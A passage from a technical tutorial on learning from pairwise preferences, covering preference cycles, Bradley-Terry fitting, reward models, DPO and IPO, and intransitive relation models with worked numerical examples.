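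There are six ways to rank three responses. Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of all ways of dividing a population among these six rankings produce a majority cycle. If three people instead pick their rankings at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. With very many people, this rises only to about 8.8%.

So adding people makes little difference, but adding responses makes a large one. Among 120 responses we can form 40 separate sets of three. If three people rank all the responses at random, each set has a 5.6% chance of being cyclic, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 escape is (17/18)⁴⁰, or about 10%, even before we look at the sets that overlap. Liu and colleagues prove in general that, with three or more people and n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants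 c₁ and c₂. (Dong and colleagues cite this as a result about a growing number of annotators, but the number that grows is the number of responses.)

The theorem also covers some rankings that are not uniformly random. In the Luce model, each person builds a ranking from the top down, and the chance that a response comes next is proportional to its weight. A cycle still becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, if all the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds.

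This is a weaker obstacle than the "impossibility" in the paper's title suggests. A single cycle among hundreds of responses is enough for the impossibility to hold, however narrow the majorities in that cycle. A reward model must then get at least one pair wrong, but it may get nearly all the others right. The bounds on the weights also limit how strongly people can agree, but real answers to a prompt can include some that almost everyone rejects.

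### Richer features and hidden cycles

A reward model converts a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from those numbers alone. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues show that the choice of embedding therefore affects which cycles the model encounters.

The three responses in the 2/3 cycle have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third, so it must predict ½ for that pair, where the true probability is 1/3. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, but no scores can fit the full cycle.

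For the general case, let p be the pooled probability that one response beats another. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same through the embedding, and let q be the probability that the reward model predicts. Write KL(a‖b) for the extra log loss from predicting b when the true probability is a. The excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a model that knows p exactly, is then

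excess loss = average of KL(p‖p̃) + average of KL(p̃‖q).

The first term is the *embedding loss*, which comes from treating different responses as the same. The second is the *agreement cost*, which comes from forcing the remaining distinctions into one set of scores. The split is exact because p̃ averages p over precisely the pairs for which the reward model must make the same prediction.

In the three-response example, using only the first feature hides the cycle. The first and third responses form one group, which beats the second response with an average probability of ½, because one member wins two thirds of the time and the other wins one third. The agreement cost is therefore zero, and the embedding loss is 0.057 nats per comparison of two different responses. With both features, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057, so the total is unchanged.

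Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss, under a mild limit on how far apart the scores may be:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²K.

Here e is the mean squared difference between p and p̃. K is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least ½ + δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided pair, and ℓ is the log-odds that correspond to ½ + δ. For the 2/3 cycle with both features, the bound is about 0.012 nats and the true excess loss is 0.038. (That is two thirds of 0.057, because their sampling compares a response with itself a third of the time.)

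If each larger embedding keeps all the distinctions of the smaller ones, e can only fall as the embedding grows. A constant embedding hides every cycle, but a strong cycle in the pooled preferences must appear once e is small enough. The proof shows that a lower bound on K always rises, but not that K itself does.

They conclude from this that an intermediate embedding size may be best. However, if a fine embedding keeps every distinction that a coarse one makes, any reward available with the coarse embedding is also available with the fine one, so the lowest attainable excess loss cannot be higher with the fine embedding. A rise in the total must have another cause, such as the limit on the scores or a fit that stopped short of the optimum.

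Their experiments used synthetic data and three real datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes on a continuous scale, Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot dialogues. They turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences, embedded the items with two pretrained sentence encoders, and varied the number of dimensions. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as dimensions were added, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

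The pattern was similar for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. However, that evaluation kept the trained model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of items, so the curves don't show the best fit at each size. A rising agreement cost doesn't prove that the data contain cycles, because any non-zero cycle sum produces such a cost, even with the acyclic probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7.

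Training the embedding and the reward together does not reliably reduce either term. Dong and colleagues analysed repeated rounds in which the system refits the reward and then shifts its responses towards those that score well. They found that the process can stop changing only when all remaining responses have the same reward. In a synthetic run of ten rounds, the total excess loss rose.

### Experiments with people

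Pooling can't explain a cycle in one person's answers to the same questions. Tversky set out to produce such cycles reliably, not to measure how common they are. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. At each step between them, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the payoff fell by 25 cents. A card showed each payoff as a number and each probability as the black sector of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the higher payoff when two gambles were adjacent in the range, but to choose the higher probability when the gambles were far apart.

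Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, they made each of the ten pairwise choices 20 times. The first participant took the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbours, but in only 15% of choices between the two extremes. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violations were statistically significant for five of them under Tversky's test.

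In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected the students who seemed prone to cycles, this time 15, and built profiles to suit each person's threshold for noticing a difference in intellect. Cycles appeared in 31% of the sets of three, compared with the 20% expected under the best-fitting model with weak stochastic transitivity. None of the 15 realised that their choices were intransitive. One said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the rule behind the pattern a reasonable way to choose.

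Tversky also analysed a more general way of choosing, in which people compare options one feature at a time, apply a function to each difference and add up the results. He proved that with three or more features, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if every function is linear. A tenant who minds a €100 difference in rent far more than ten times as much as a €10 difference can therefore have cyclic preferences, even though she considers every feature.

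Regenwetter and colleagues object that a cycle in a person's choice frequencies does not show that the person's preferences are cyclic. They describe a student who offers his advisor two of three campus locations, A, B and C, for each meeting. She always picks the one nearer to the building where she teaches that day, and her teaching rotates among three buildings. From nearest to farthest, the locations are ordered ABC from the first building, BCA from the second and CAB from the third. She therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, although her ranking is transitive every day.

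They propose a different test, which assumes that a person has some ranking at each moment but that the ranking may change. At any moment when she ranks x over y and y over z, she must also rank x over z. These two preferences coincide with probability at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1, so

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

With forced choices among up to five options, a mixture of rankings can produce the data exactly when all these *triangle inequalities* hold. Data can satisfy them and violate weak stochastic transitivity, or the reverse. The 2/3 cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity but satisfies the triangle inequalities, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1, the largest value allowed. The probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate a triangle inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

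When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to Tversky's eight selected participants, six broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so significantly. Tversky's own test had used the wrong statistical distribution. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that, with the correct one, only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. Among 107 datasets pooled across participants from other studies, Regenwetter and colleagues found four significant violations of the triangle inequalities, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level.

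They then ran their own experiment with 18 students who were not preselected. It used three sets of five gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Two of the 54 resulting datasets, both from the same student, violated the inequalities significantly. Some students who passed had cycles in up to 55 of 200 sets of three gambles, slightly more than the 50 expected from coin tosses.

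A person with a fixed cyclic preference can pass the test, because their answers satisfy the triangle inequalities if they answer wrongly at least a third of the time. A transitive person can also produce data that a utility model cannot fit. The advisor is transitive every day, but without information about where she is teaching, her comparisons form the 2/3 cycle, and the best a utility model can do is assign equal scores. Including her location as a feature removes the cycle.

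Researchers still disagree about the evidence for cycles in human preferences. *Risky decision making*, in *Judgment and Decision Making*, lists several recent studies that failed to replicate Tversky's pattern. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) re-examined a brain-imaging study of intransitive choice and argued that its index of intransitivity was not based on any quantitative model of choice.

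In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) instead count several successful replications. They reanalysed Tversky's data and four later studies with two models that compare gambles feature by feature. For two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions, the best-fitting version violated weak stochastic transitivity and fitted well. They also cite Bayesian analyses that found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight participants, and against the triangle inequalities for three. In the replications, the shares were over 20% and about a quarter, respectively. The conclusion depends partly on the method, because a significance test rejects transitivity only when the violation is large, whereas a Bayesian comparison can favour a cyclic model that fits somewhat better.

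Other gambles may produce cycles more readily. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) used lotteries based on the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, in which lotteries form a loop and each is likely to pay more than the next. For example, suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 euros with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. A pays more than B with probability 5/9, as does B compared with C, and C compared with A. Someone who always takes the lottery that is likelier to pay more will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. For some of their lotteries, they found that a cycle was the most common pattern, even after they considered transitive explanations with noise.

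### Language models as judges

Developers now often ask a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and such a judge can produce cycles too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often their answers beat those of a fixed baseline model. For each instruction, a judge compared three models' answers in pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, because judges often favour an answer for its position.

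As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo gave intransitive verdicts on 4% of instructions when the three models it compared differed clearly in quality, and on 8% when they were similar. However similar the models were, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave intransitive verdicts on 21% to 23% of instructions, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. Both judges date from 2023, so these rates may not hold for current models. Position bias explained only part of the intransitivity. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt to reduce intransitivity with six different prompt templates had limited success.

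A count of cycles gives slight and severe inconsistencies the same weight. Xu and colleagues therefore added a measure based on the same property as the cycle sum. In each set of three win rates, they used the Bradley-Terry model to predict each one from the other two, and measured how far each prediction was from the judge's actual preference. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo on this measure.

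When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models compared. Pooling preferences can create cycles, as in Condorcet's example, but here it removed them, probably because transitive verdicts outnumbered the few intransitive ones. The ranking by averaged win rate still changed with the choice of baseline model. They got a more stable ranking by comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. Its Kendall rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, was 86.3%, up from 82.1% with a fixed baseline.

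## Fitting a utility function to comparisons

A utility function can describe comparisons well when they contain few cycles or none. To find one, we treat each comparison as a constraint on an unobserved function u, so "A over B" becomes u(A) > u(B). A function that satisfies all these constraints is called a one-way utility, and one exists exactly when the comparisons contain no cycle.

Real data usually contain contradictions, so Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier describe the task as finding a function that agrees with the constraints as much as possible. The methods differ in the functions they allow and in how they penalise a violated constraint. With all of them, the learned function can evaluate new options without further questions to the person, an advantage that Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*.

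### Comparison training

An early example comes from backgammon, where a player typically has about 20 legal moves. A previous program had learned from numerical scores for individual moves. Tesauro (1989), in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, gave two reasons to abandon the scores. An expert would need a very long time to score every move, including the many obviously bad ones, and experts don't think in scores anyway. Recording the move the expert plays is easier, and it gives one comparison between that move and each alternative.

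The new network received the two board positions that would result from two moves, and learned to output 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was. An ordinary network trained to do this is a relation model. It might prefer a different position when the two swap places, and its preferences might form cycles. Tesauro prevented both problems by building the network from two mirrored halves, each of which reduces one position to a single number. The halves share their weights, except that their numbers enter the output with opposite signs. Swapping the positions therefore reverses the output exactly, and cycles are impossible because the network ranks positions by comparing real numbers. After training, either half is a utility function for board positions.

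The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. In the largest and hardest category of positions, the network chose the expert's move 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the network trained on scores. It also won 64% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, up from 59%. It had about 300 weights instead of 8,000. Training on comparisons may not explain all of the improvement, because the two networks encoded the board differently and the old scores were noisy. Hidden layers did not improve the results, so the utility function used here was just a weighted sum of board features.

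### Linear utilities as a separating plane

With a weighted sum u(x) = w·x, the constraint u(A) > u(B) becomes w·(A − B) > 0, where A and B are the flats' feature lists. Each comparison becomes a point, the winner's features minus the loser's. The weights define a plane through the origin, and we want all the points on the same side of it. If we add the mirror image of each point (loser minus winner) as a negative example, any program that separates two classes with a plane can find the weights.

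Suppose each €100 of rent lowers the tenant's utility by a, each 10 square metres raise it by s, and each 5 minutes of commuting lower it by c. Flat A is €100 cheaper than B, 20 square metres smaller and 15 minutes closer, so "A over B" requires a − 2s + 3c > 0. Similarly, "B over C" requires 2a + s − 5c > 0. Many sets of weights satisfy both conditions. The table gives the utilities under two of them and adds a new flat D, which costs €1,100, has 70 square metres and is 25 minutes away.

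| Flat | a = 1, s = 1, c = 0.5 | a = 4, s = 1, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | −36 |
| B | −7.5 | −41 |
| C | −8 | −45 |
| D | −6.5 | −42 |

Both choices rank A above B above C, but the first puts D at the top and the second puts it third. Two comparisons are too few to determine how the tenant weighs rent against space.

If the comparisons contradict one another, no plane separates the points perfectly, and we need a loss function that penalises each violation. Wirth and colleagues list several, all based on the winner's lead d = u(winner) − u(loser). The most obvious one counts the violated constraints, but it is hard to optimise and treats small and large violations the same. The *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − d), is zero if the winner leads by at least 1 and otherwise equals the shortfall.

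In label ranking, each flat needs its own weights for the tenant's features. In *Constraint Classification for Multiclass Classification and Ranking*, Har-Peled, Roth and Zimak reduce this problem to a single plane as well, with a construction from the 1960s. They join the weights for all the flats into one long list. If a tenant with features x prefers A to C, they write x in A's part of an equally long list, −x in C's part and zeros elsewhere. For a tenant with an income of 3 (in thousands of euros) and a household of 1, this gives (3, 1, 0, 0, −3, −1). The product of the two lists is u_A(x) − u_C(x), so the constraint again requires a point to lie on the positive side of a plane.

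A tenant doesn't have to rank all the flats, because each of her preferences contributes its own point. But the method always outputs a full ranking, even when her preferences are incomplete, and it breaks ties by the flats' position in the list.

Har-Peled and colleagues compared their method with the common practice of training one classifier per label to separate that label from all the others. They constructed an example in which the separate classifiers fail even though a suitable set of linear utilities exists. Their method also made fewer errors on several standard datasets, but they found no significant difference in preliminary tests on language tasks such as part-of-speech tagging.

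### Bradley-Terry estimation

The hinge loss can tell us which flat should score higher, but not how often the tenant will choose it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the utility gap gives the log-odds, so x beats y with probability σ(u(x) − u(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Maximum likelihood* estimation looks for the utilities that make the recorded results most probable, which is the same as minimising

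loss = −Σ ln σ(u(winner) − u(loser)),

where the sum runs over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave the actual winner a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave ½, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. Gradient descent raises the winner's utility and lowers the loser's, by more when the result was more surprising. These adjustments cancel out when every flat's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

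Suppose A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons, B beats C in 3 of 4, and nobody compares A with C. Let g be u(A) − u(B). The four comparisons of A with B add −3 ln σ(g) − ln σ(−g) to the negative log-likelihood. This is smallest when σ(g) = ¾, which is odds of 3 to 1, so g is ln 3, or about 1.10. The gap between B and C is the same, so if we set u(C) to 0, then u(B) is 1.10 and u(A) is 2.20. The gap between A and C is 2 ln 3 = ln 9, which is odds of 9 to 1, so the fitted probability that A beats C is 0.9.

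We can make this prediction because we assume a complete order. If we estimated a separate probability for each pair, we would know nothing about how A compares with C. The assumption also leaves fewer quantities to estimate, and the difference grows with the number of options. A hundred flats have 4,950 pairs but only 99 independent utility gaps.

The figure of 0.9 depends on the shape of σ. If we assume normally distributed noise instead, the same data give 0.91. Completeness and transitivity alone imply only that A ranks above C. Adding strong stochastic transitivity would imply that A beats C at least 75% of the time.

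The eight comparisons can't test the prediction because they contain no loop, so they wouldn't show a cycle if there were one. Suppose that C beats A three times out of four, perhaps because the tenant cares about the commute when she sees those two flats together. The model still fits the eight comparisons just as well, but its prediction for A and C has an average log loss of 1.75 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss.

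Four comparisons of A with C would probably expose the error, but the model can't correct it without making its other predictions worse. If C wins three of the four, the results form an evenly balanced cycle, so the best-fitting utilities are again all equal. The predicted probability that A beats B then drops from 0.75 to 0.5, even though the tenant's answers about A and B haven't changed.

Even if the model is right, eight comparisons are too few for a precise estimate. The standard error of the log-odds of A over C is about 1.6, so an approximate 95% interval for the probability runs from 0.27 to 0.995.

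### What the comparisons determine

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in utility, so the utilities 2.20, 1.10 and 0 make the same predictions as 102.20, 101.10 and 100. The data determine the utilities only up to an added constant, which we can fix by setting one utility to 0 or making them sum to 0.

We can't change the unit in the same way. If we doubled the utilities, the predicted probability of A over B would rise from 0.75 to 0.9. Only the zero point is arbitrary, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls the reward in a Bradley-Terry model "scale-free" on the grounds that only differences matter.

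The unit depends on how noisy the answers are. Suppose the tenant's tastes stay the same, but she reads the advertisements more carefully and now picks A over B nine times in ten. The fitted gap doubles from ln 3 to ln 9. A large gap can mean a strong preference or careful answers, so we can interpret it as strength of preference only if we assume the noise is the same throughout.

If the tenant never makes a mistake, she picks A over B every time whether A is slightly better or much better, so we can learn only ordinal utility from her choices. The Bradley-Terry model can measure gaps in utility only because people are inconsistent.

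Pooling comparisons from different people leaves even more undetermined. Suppose half of all tenants rank three flats A ≻ B ≻ C and the other half rank them C ≻ B ≻ A. Tenants then split 50–50 on every pair. They would also split 50–50 if half ranked the flats A ≻ C ≻ B and the other half B ≻ C ≻ A. If each tenant answers only one question, no amount of data can distinguish these two populations, although B is everyone's second choice in the first and nobody's in the second. Raheja and Pochhi report a general result of this kind for groups with different preferences, and note that identifying the groups requires rankings of three or more options.

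### When there is no finite or unique estimate

Suppose B had beaten C in all four comparisons instead of three. The model gives those four results a joint probability of 0.97 with a gap of 5 and 0.9998 with a gap of 10. A larger gap always makes the results more probable, so there is no best estimate.

In 1957, L. R. Ford Jr. found the exact condition for avoiding this. We draw an arrow from x to y if x has beaten y at least once. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains that, once we fix the added constant, there is exactly one estimate if and only if the arrows lead from every option to every other, directly or through other options. They do in the original example, because B beat A once and C beat B once.

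To see why, suppose the condition fails. We can then split the options into two groups, S and T, so that no member of S has ever beaten a member of T. *ChoiceRank* (2016) uses the same split in a proof for a related model of choice. Now add the same amount to every utility in T. Predictions within each group don't change. What happens between the groups depends on whether anyone compared them:

- If members of T have beaten members of S, those results become more probable. The likelihood keeps rising as the groups move apart, and no finite estimate is best.
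- If nobody compared the groups, the likelihood stays the same. Infinitely many estimates are equally good, and the data can't determine which group is better.

The second case arises if one set of tenants compares only flats in Paris and another only flats in Lyon. A program may return a single list of scores, but its starting values or some other convention will determine where the Paris flats sit relative to the Lyon flats. One comparison between the cities only turns the second case into the first, so we need at least one win for a Paris flat over a Lyon flat and at least one the other way.

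*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that we can therefore check Ford's condition only after seeing the results. Statisticians have looked for conditions that make it likely to hold, such as enough comparisons and utilities that are not too far apart. With small samples, it often fails. If the true probabilities in our example are 0.75 for both pairs and we compare each pair four times, at least one pair has the same winner every time in 54% of cases, and then there is no finite estimate. With 20 comparisons of each pair, this happens in only 0.6% of cases.

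Features can let us use comparisons from one group of items to rank items in another, even if nobody compared the two groups. If the same weighted sum applies in Lyon and Paris, we can use the weight on space learned in Lyon to rank flats in Paris. This works only if tenants in both cities value space in the same way, which comparisons within each city can't guarantee.

Linear utilities can also lack a finite estimate, which happens when they fit the data perfectly. If the weights w satisfy every constraint, then 2w satisfies them with twice the margin and makes every recorded result more probable, so the Bradley-Terry likelihood has no maximum. The hinge loss doesn't have this problem, and a separating plane is ideal for it. The usual remedy for the likelihood is to penalize large weights or utilities, or to stop training early.

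### Gaussian-process utilities

Such a penalty can also express a belief about what utility functions are like. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, start from a probability distribution over utility functions where options with similar features tend to have similar utilities. This allows curved functions. Benavoli and Azzimonti consider an imaginary person, Alice, who has three favourite room temperatures, one each for exercise, work and relaxation. A weighted sum with temperature as its only feature could not represent her preferences, because it would always rank either the hottest room or the coldest first.

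Chu and Ghahramani assume that normally distributed noise with standard deviation s affects each utility whenever someone makes a comparison. The probability that x beats y is then Φ((u(x) − u(y))/(√2·s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The most probable utilities minimise

−Σ ln Φ((u(winner) − u(loser))/(√2·s)) + ½ uᵀK⁻¹u.

Here u is the list of utilities, and the matrix K gives how strongly the utilities of each pair of options vary together before we see any data. The first term rewards agreement with the comparisons, and the second penalises utilities that are large or that differ sharply between similar options. The expression is convex, so a standard optimiser won't get stuck in a local minimum. The penalty also keeps the utilities finite when one flat wins every comparison.

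The method gives a distribution over utilities instead of a single estimate. Chu and Ghahramani approximate it with a normal distribution around the most probable utilities. Let m be the expected difference in utility between x and y, and let v be the remaining uncertainty about that difference, expressed as a variance. The predicted probability that x beats y is

Φ(m/√(2s² + v)).

Take m = 1 and 2s² = 1. If we know the difference exactly, v is 0 and the prediction is 0.84. If v is 3, the prediction is 0.69, and if v is 8, it is 0.63. Uncertainty pulls the prediction towards ½, especially for flats unlike any that the tenant has compared. The prediction is also close to ½ when the comparisons show that two flats are nearly equal, but v is then small, whereas it is large when the comparisons give little information about the flats. A program could use v to choose its next question, as Chu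 and Ghahramani suggest for future work.

This uncertainty is only about which utility function is right; the model still assumes that the tenant has one. Every function in the distribution ranks all the flats without cycles, so even a very uncertain model gives zero probability to her finding two flats incomparable.

The main practical drawback is computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of distinct options, so doubling the options multiplies the time by about eight. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe approximations that make the time grow roughly in proportion to the number of options. They also report an exact alternative to the normal approximation, since the true distribution belongs to a known family of skewed distributions that a program can sample from efficiently.

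### Reward models and direct preference optimization

A reward model is usually a Bradley-Terry model in which a neural network computes the score r of each response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the usual loss as the average of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where both responses answer the same prompt. This is close to comparison training, since one network scores both responses and the loss depends on the difference between their scores.

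People compare responses only within a prompt, so we could add 5 to the score of every response to one prompt without changing the loss. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't establish that the first response is better. The network's scores may still be comparable across prompts because it uses the same weights for all of them, but the comparisons don't require this.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use the reward model to train a language model. The training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the language model before this stage. If π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives response y, the best possible model gives it the probability

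π(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. An extra constant in the rewards for one prompt cancels out here, so it does no harm.

DPO solves this equation for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference between two rewards. We can put that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model on the comparisons directly.

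DPO still learns a utility function. The utility of a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. If one response beats another three times out of four, their utilities must differ by ln 3, as before. To produce that difference, training has to multiply the reference model's odds of the winner relative to the loser by 3 if β = 1, and by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, if β = 0.1. As Raheja and Pochhi observe, DPO removes the reward model but keeps the step that converts pairwise preferences into scores for single responses. It therefore assumes a complete and transitive order, just as a reward model does.

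It also has the same problem with one-sided results. If a dataset contains only one judgment per pair, each winner has won every comparison with its loser. The loss then keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, whatever the value of β, and the language model can drift far from the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi describe this as overfitting to deterministic preferences. Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses it by replacing the logarithmic loss with (d − 1)², where d is the winner's lead, which also penalizes a lead of more than 1.

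The choice of loss affects what the model learns from the same results. The table gives the gap between A and B that minimises each loss, and the gap between A and C that follows if B also beats C in 3 of 4 comparisons. The units differ from row to row.

| Loss | Gap if A beats B in 3 of 4 | Gap if A beats B in 4 of 4 | Gap between A and C, with 3 of 4 in both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | Any value from 1 up | 2 |
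| Bradley-Terry, DPO | 1.10 | No finite value | 2.20 |
| Normal noise (√2·s = 1), no penalty | 0.67 | No finite value | 1.35 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The hinge loss gives a gap of 1 for any majority, regardless of how often A won. IPO's gap does depend on how often A won, and it stays finite, but the gaps still add up along the chain. IPO puts A ahead of C by 1, the same lead it would give a response that had won every direct comparison.

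Bradley-Terry losses remain standard. Rawat calls RLHF the predominant method for aligning large language models, and Raheja and Pochhi class RLHF, DPO and two newer methods, SimPO and GRPO, as Bradley-Terry methods. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the utility, so longer responses have no built-in advantage or disadvantage. It also requires the preferred response's utility to exceed the other's by a set margin. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) departs further from the Bradley-Terry model because it learns from single responses that people have marked as good or bad and needs no comparisons.

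## Fitting a preference relation to comparisons

A relation model takes two options and predicts the winner, without scoring either one alone. It can learn from the same list of comparisons as a utility model, and the simplest version just keeps a tally for each pair. Suppose A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons, B beats C in 3 of 4, and C beats A in 3 of 4. The best Bradley-Terry model gives every pair a probability of ½, while the tally gives each of these winners a probability of 0.75, which matches the data exactly. But if nobody had compared A with C, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the other two pairs would give A a 0.9 probability of beating C. The tally would give no prediction, so a relation model needs some other way to generalise to pairs that nobody has compared.

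*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) describes the general form of a preference relation as a function q(x, y) that is positive when x is preferred to y and close to zero when the choice is difficult. A utility model is the special case q(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). To learn q by ordinary classification, we put the winner's features and then the loser's in one row and label it 1. A classifier could fit these data perfectly by always predicting 1, so we add a copy of each row with the two options swapped and the label 0.

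### Adding up votes

Cohen and colleagues build their preference function from existing rankings, which they call experts. In their experiments, the options are web pages, and each expert is a different way of expanding a user's query before it goes to a search engine. For each pair of options, an expert gives a value of 1 if it ranks the first higher, 0 if it ranks the second higher, and ½ if it leaves either unranked. The preference function is the weighted average of these values.

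The program learns the weights from feedback. In each round, an expert's loss is the share of the user's stated preferences that the expert got wrong, with a vote of ½ counting as half an error. The program multiplies the expert's weight by β raised to the power of this loss, where β is between 0 and 1, and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

Suppose three experts rank the flats, one by rent, one by size and one by commute, and β is ½. The tenant says in one round that she prefers A to B, and in the next that she prefers A to C.

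| | Weights for rent, size, commute | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| After "A over B" | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After "A over C" | 0.57, 0.14, 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

With equal weights, three ordinary rankings produce exactly the 2/3 cycle. The cycle lasts as long as every weight is below ½, and here it ends when rent's weight exceeds ½. A weighted sum of scores for rent, size and commute cannot produce this cycle, because a sum of utilities is itself a utility. Votes can produce it because they don't count the size of each difference.

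Cohen and colleagues prove that, with β = ½ and N experts, the combined function's total loss is at most 2 ln N plus 1.39 times the best expert's total loss. But each expert is a ranking, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the program will reproduce a cycle in the tenant's preferences.

### One classifier for each pair of labels

In label ranking, where the features describe the tenant and the flats are identified only by name, Hüllermeier and colleagues train a separate classifier for each pair of flats. If a tenant with an income of 3 and a household of 1 prefers A to C, her preference adds one example to the data for A and C, with features (3, 1) and label 1. She adds examples for other pairs only if she has compared them too. Any two-class classification method can be used, and the classifiers can be trained in parallel.

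With a linear utility function for each flat, the weights that separate A from C are w_A − w_C. The weights for A against B and for B against C must therefore add up to the weights for A against C. The method drops this assumption. Separate linear classifiers don't have to satisfy this rule, so their predictions for one tenant can form a cycle.

This freedom requires more data. With 100 labels, there are 4,950 classifiers to train instead of 100 utility functions, so 10,000 comparisons spread evenly give each classifier about two.

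### Functions of two options

To compare two new flats, we need a single function that takes the features of both. To represent cycles, the function has to combine the two flats' features non-additively, for example by multiplying features of one by features of the other. A linear classifier on the combined row, f(x, y) = w·x + v·y + b, can't represent the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. The cycle requires f(A, B), f(B, C) and f(C, A) to be positive and f(B, A), f(C, B) and f(A, C) to be negative, but both sets of three have the same sum, (w + v)·(A + B + C) + 3b.

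Kernel methods can do this. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two options are, and from it we can construct a measure of how much one comparison should affect the prediction for another. Benavoli and colleagues set out two such constructions. For a recorded comparison of x with y and a new comparison of x′ with y′, they are

utility kernel: k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(y, x′)

intransitive kernel: k(x, x′)·k(y, y′) − k(x, y′)·k(y, x′).

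Both kernels change sign when we swap x and y, so neither model depends on the order of the options. The utility kernel always gives a function of the form u(x) − u(y). The intransitive kernel, which Pahikkala and colleagues introduced in 2010, allows cycles.

Suppose each flat has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with the others. The tenant has chosen A over B, and we want to predict A against C. The utility kernel gives 1 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the win over B counts in A's favour against C. The intransitive kernel gives 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0, so the win has no effect. It would have an effect only if B and C were similar. If preferences can form cycles, we can't assume that a flat that beats one rival will probably beat another.

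### Removing the effect of order

Developers of language models often put a prompt and two responses into one text and train a language model to predict which response is better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the prediction then depends on which response comes first, because a language model processes text in order and encodes positions. Shuffling the responses during training reduces this dependence, but they report that the output remains highly asymmetric.

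We can remove the asymmetry after training by running the model in both orders. If f(x, y) is the predicted log-odds that x wins when x comes first, we use

s(x, y) = (f(x, y) − f(y, x))/2.

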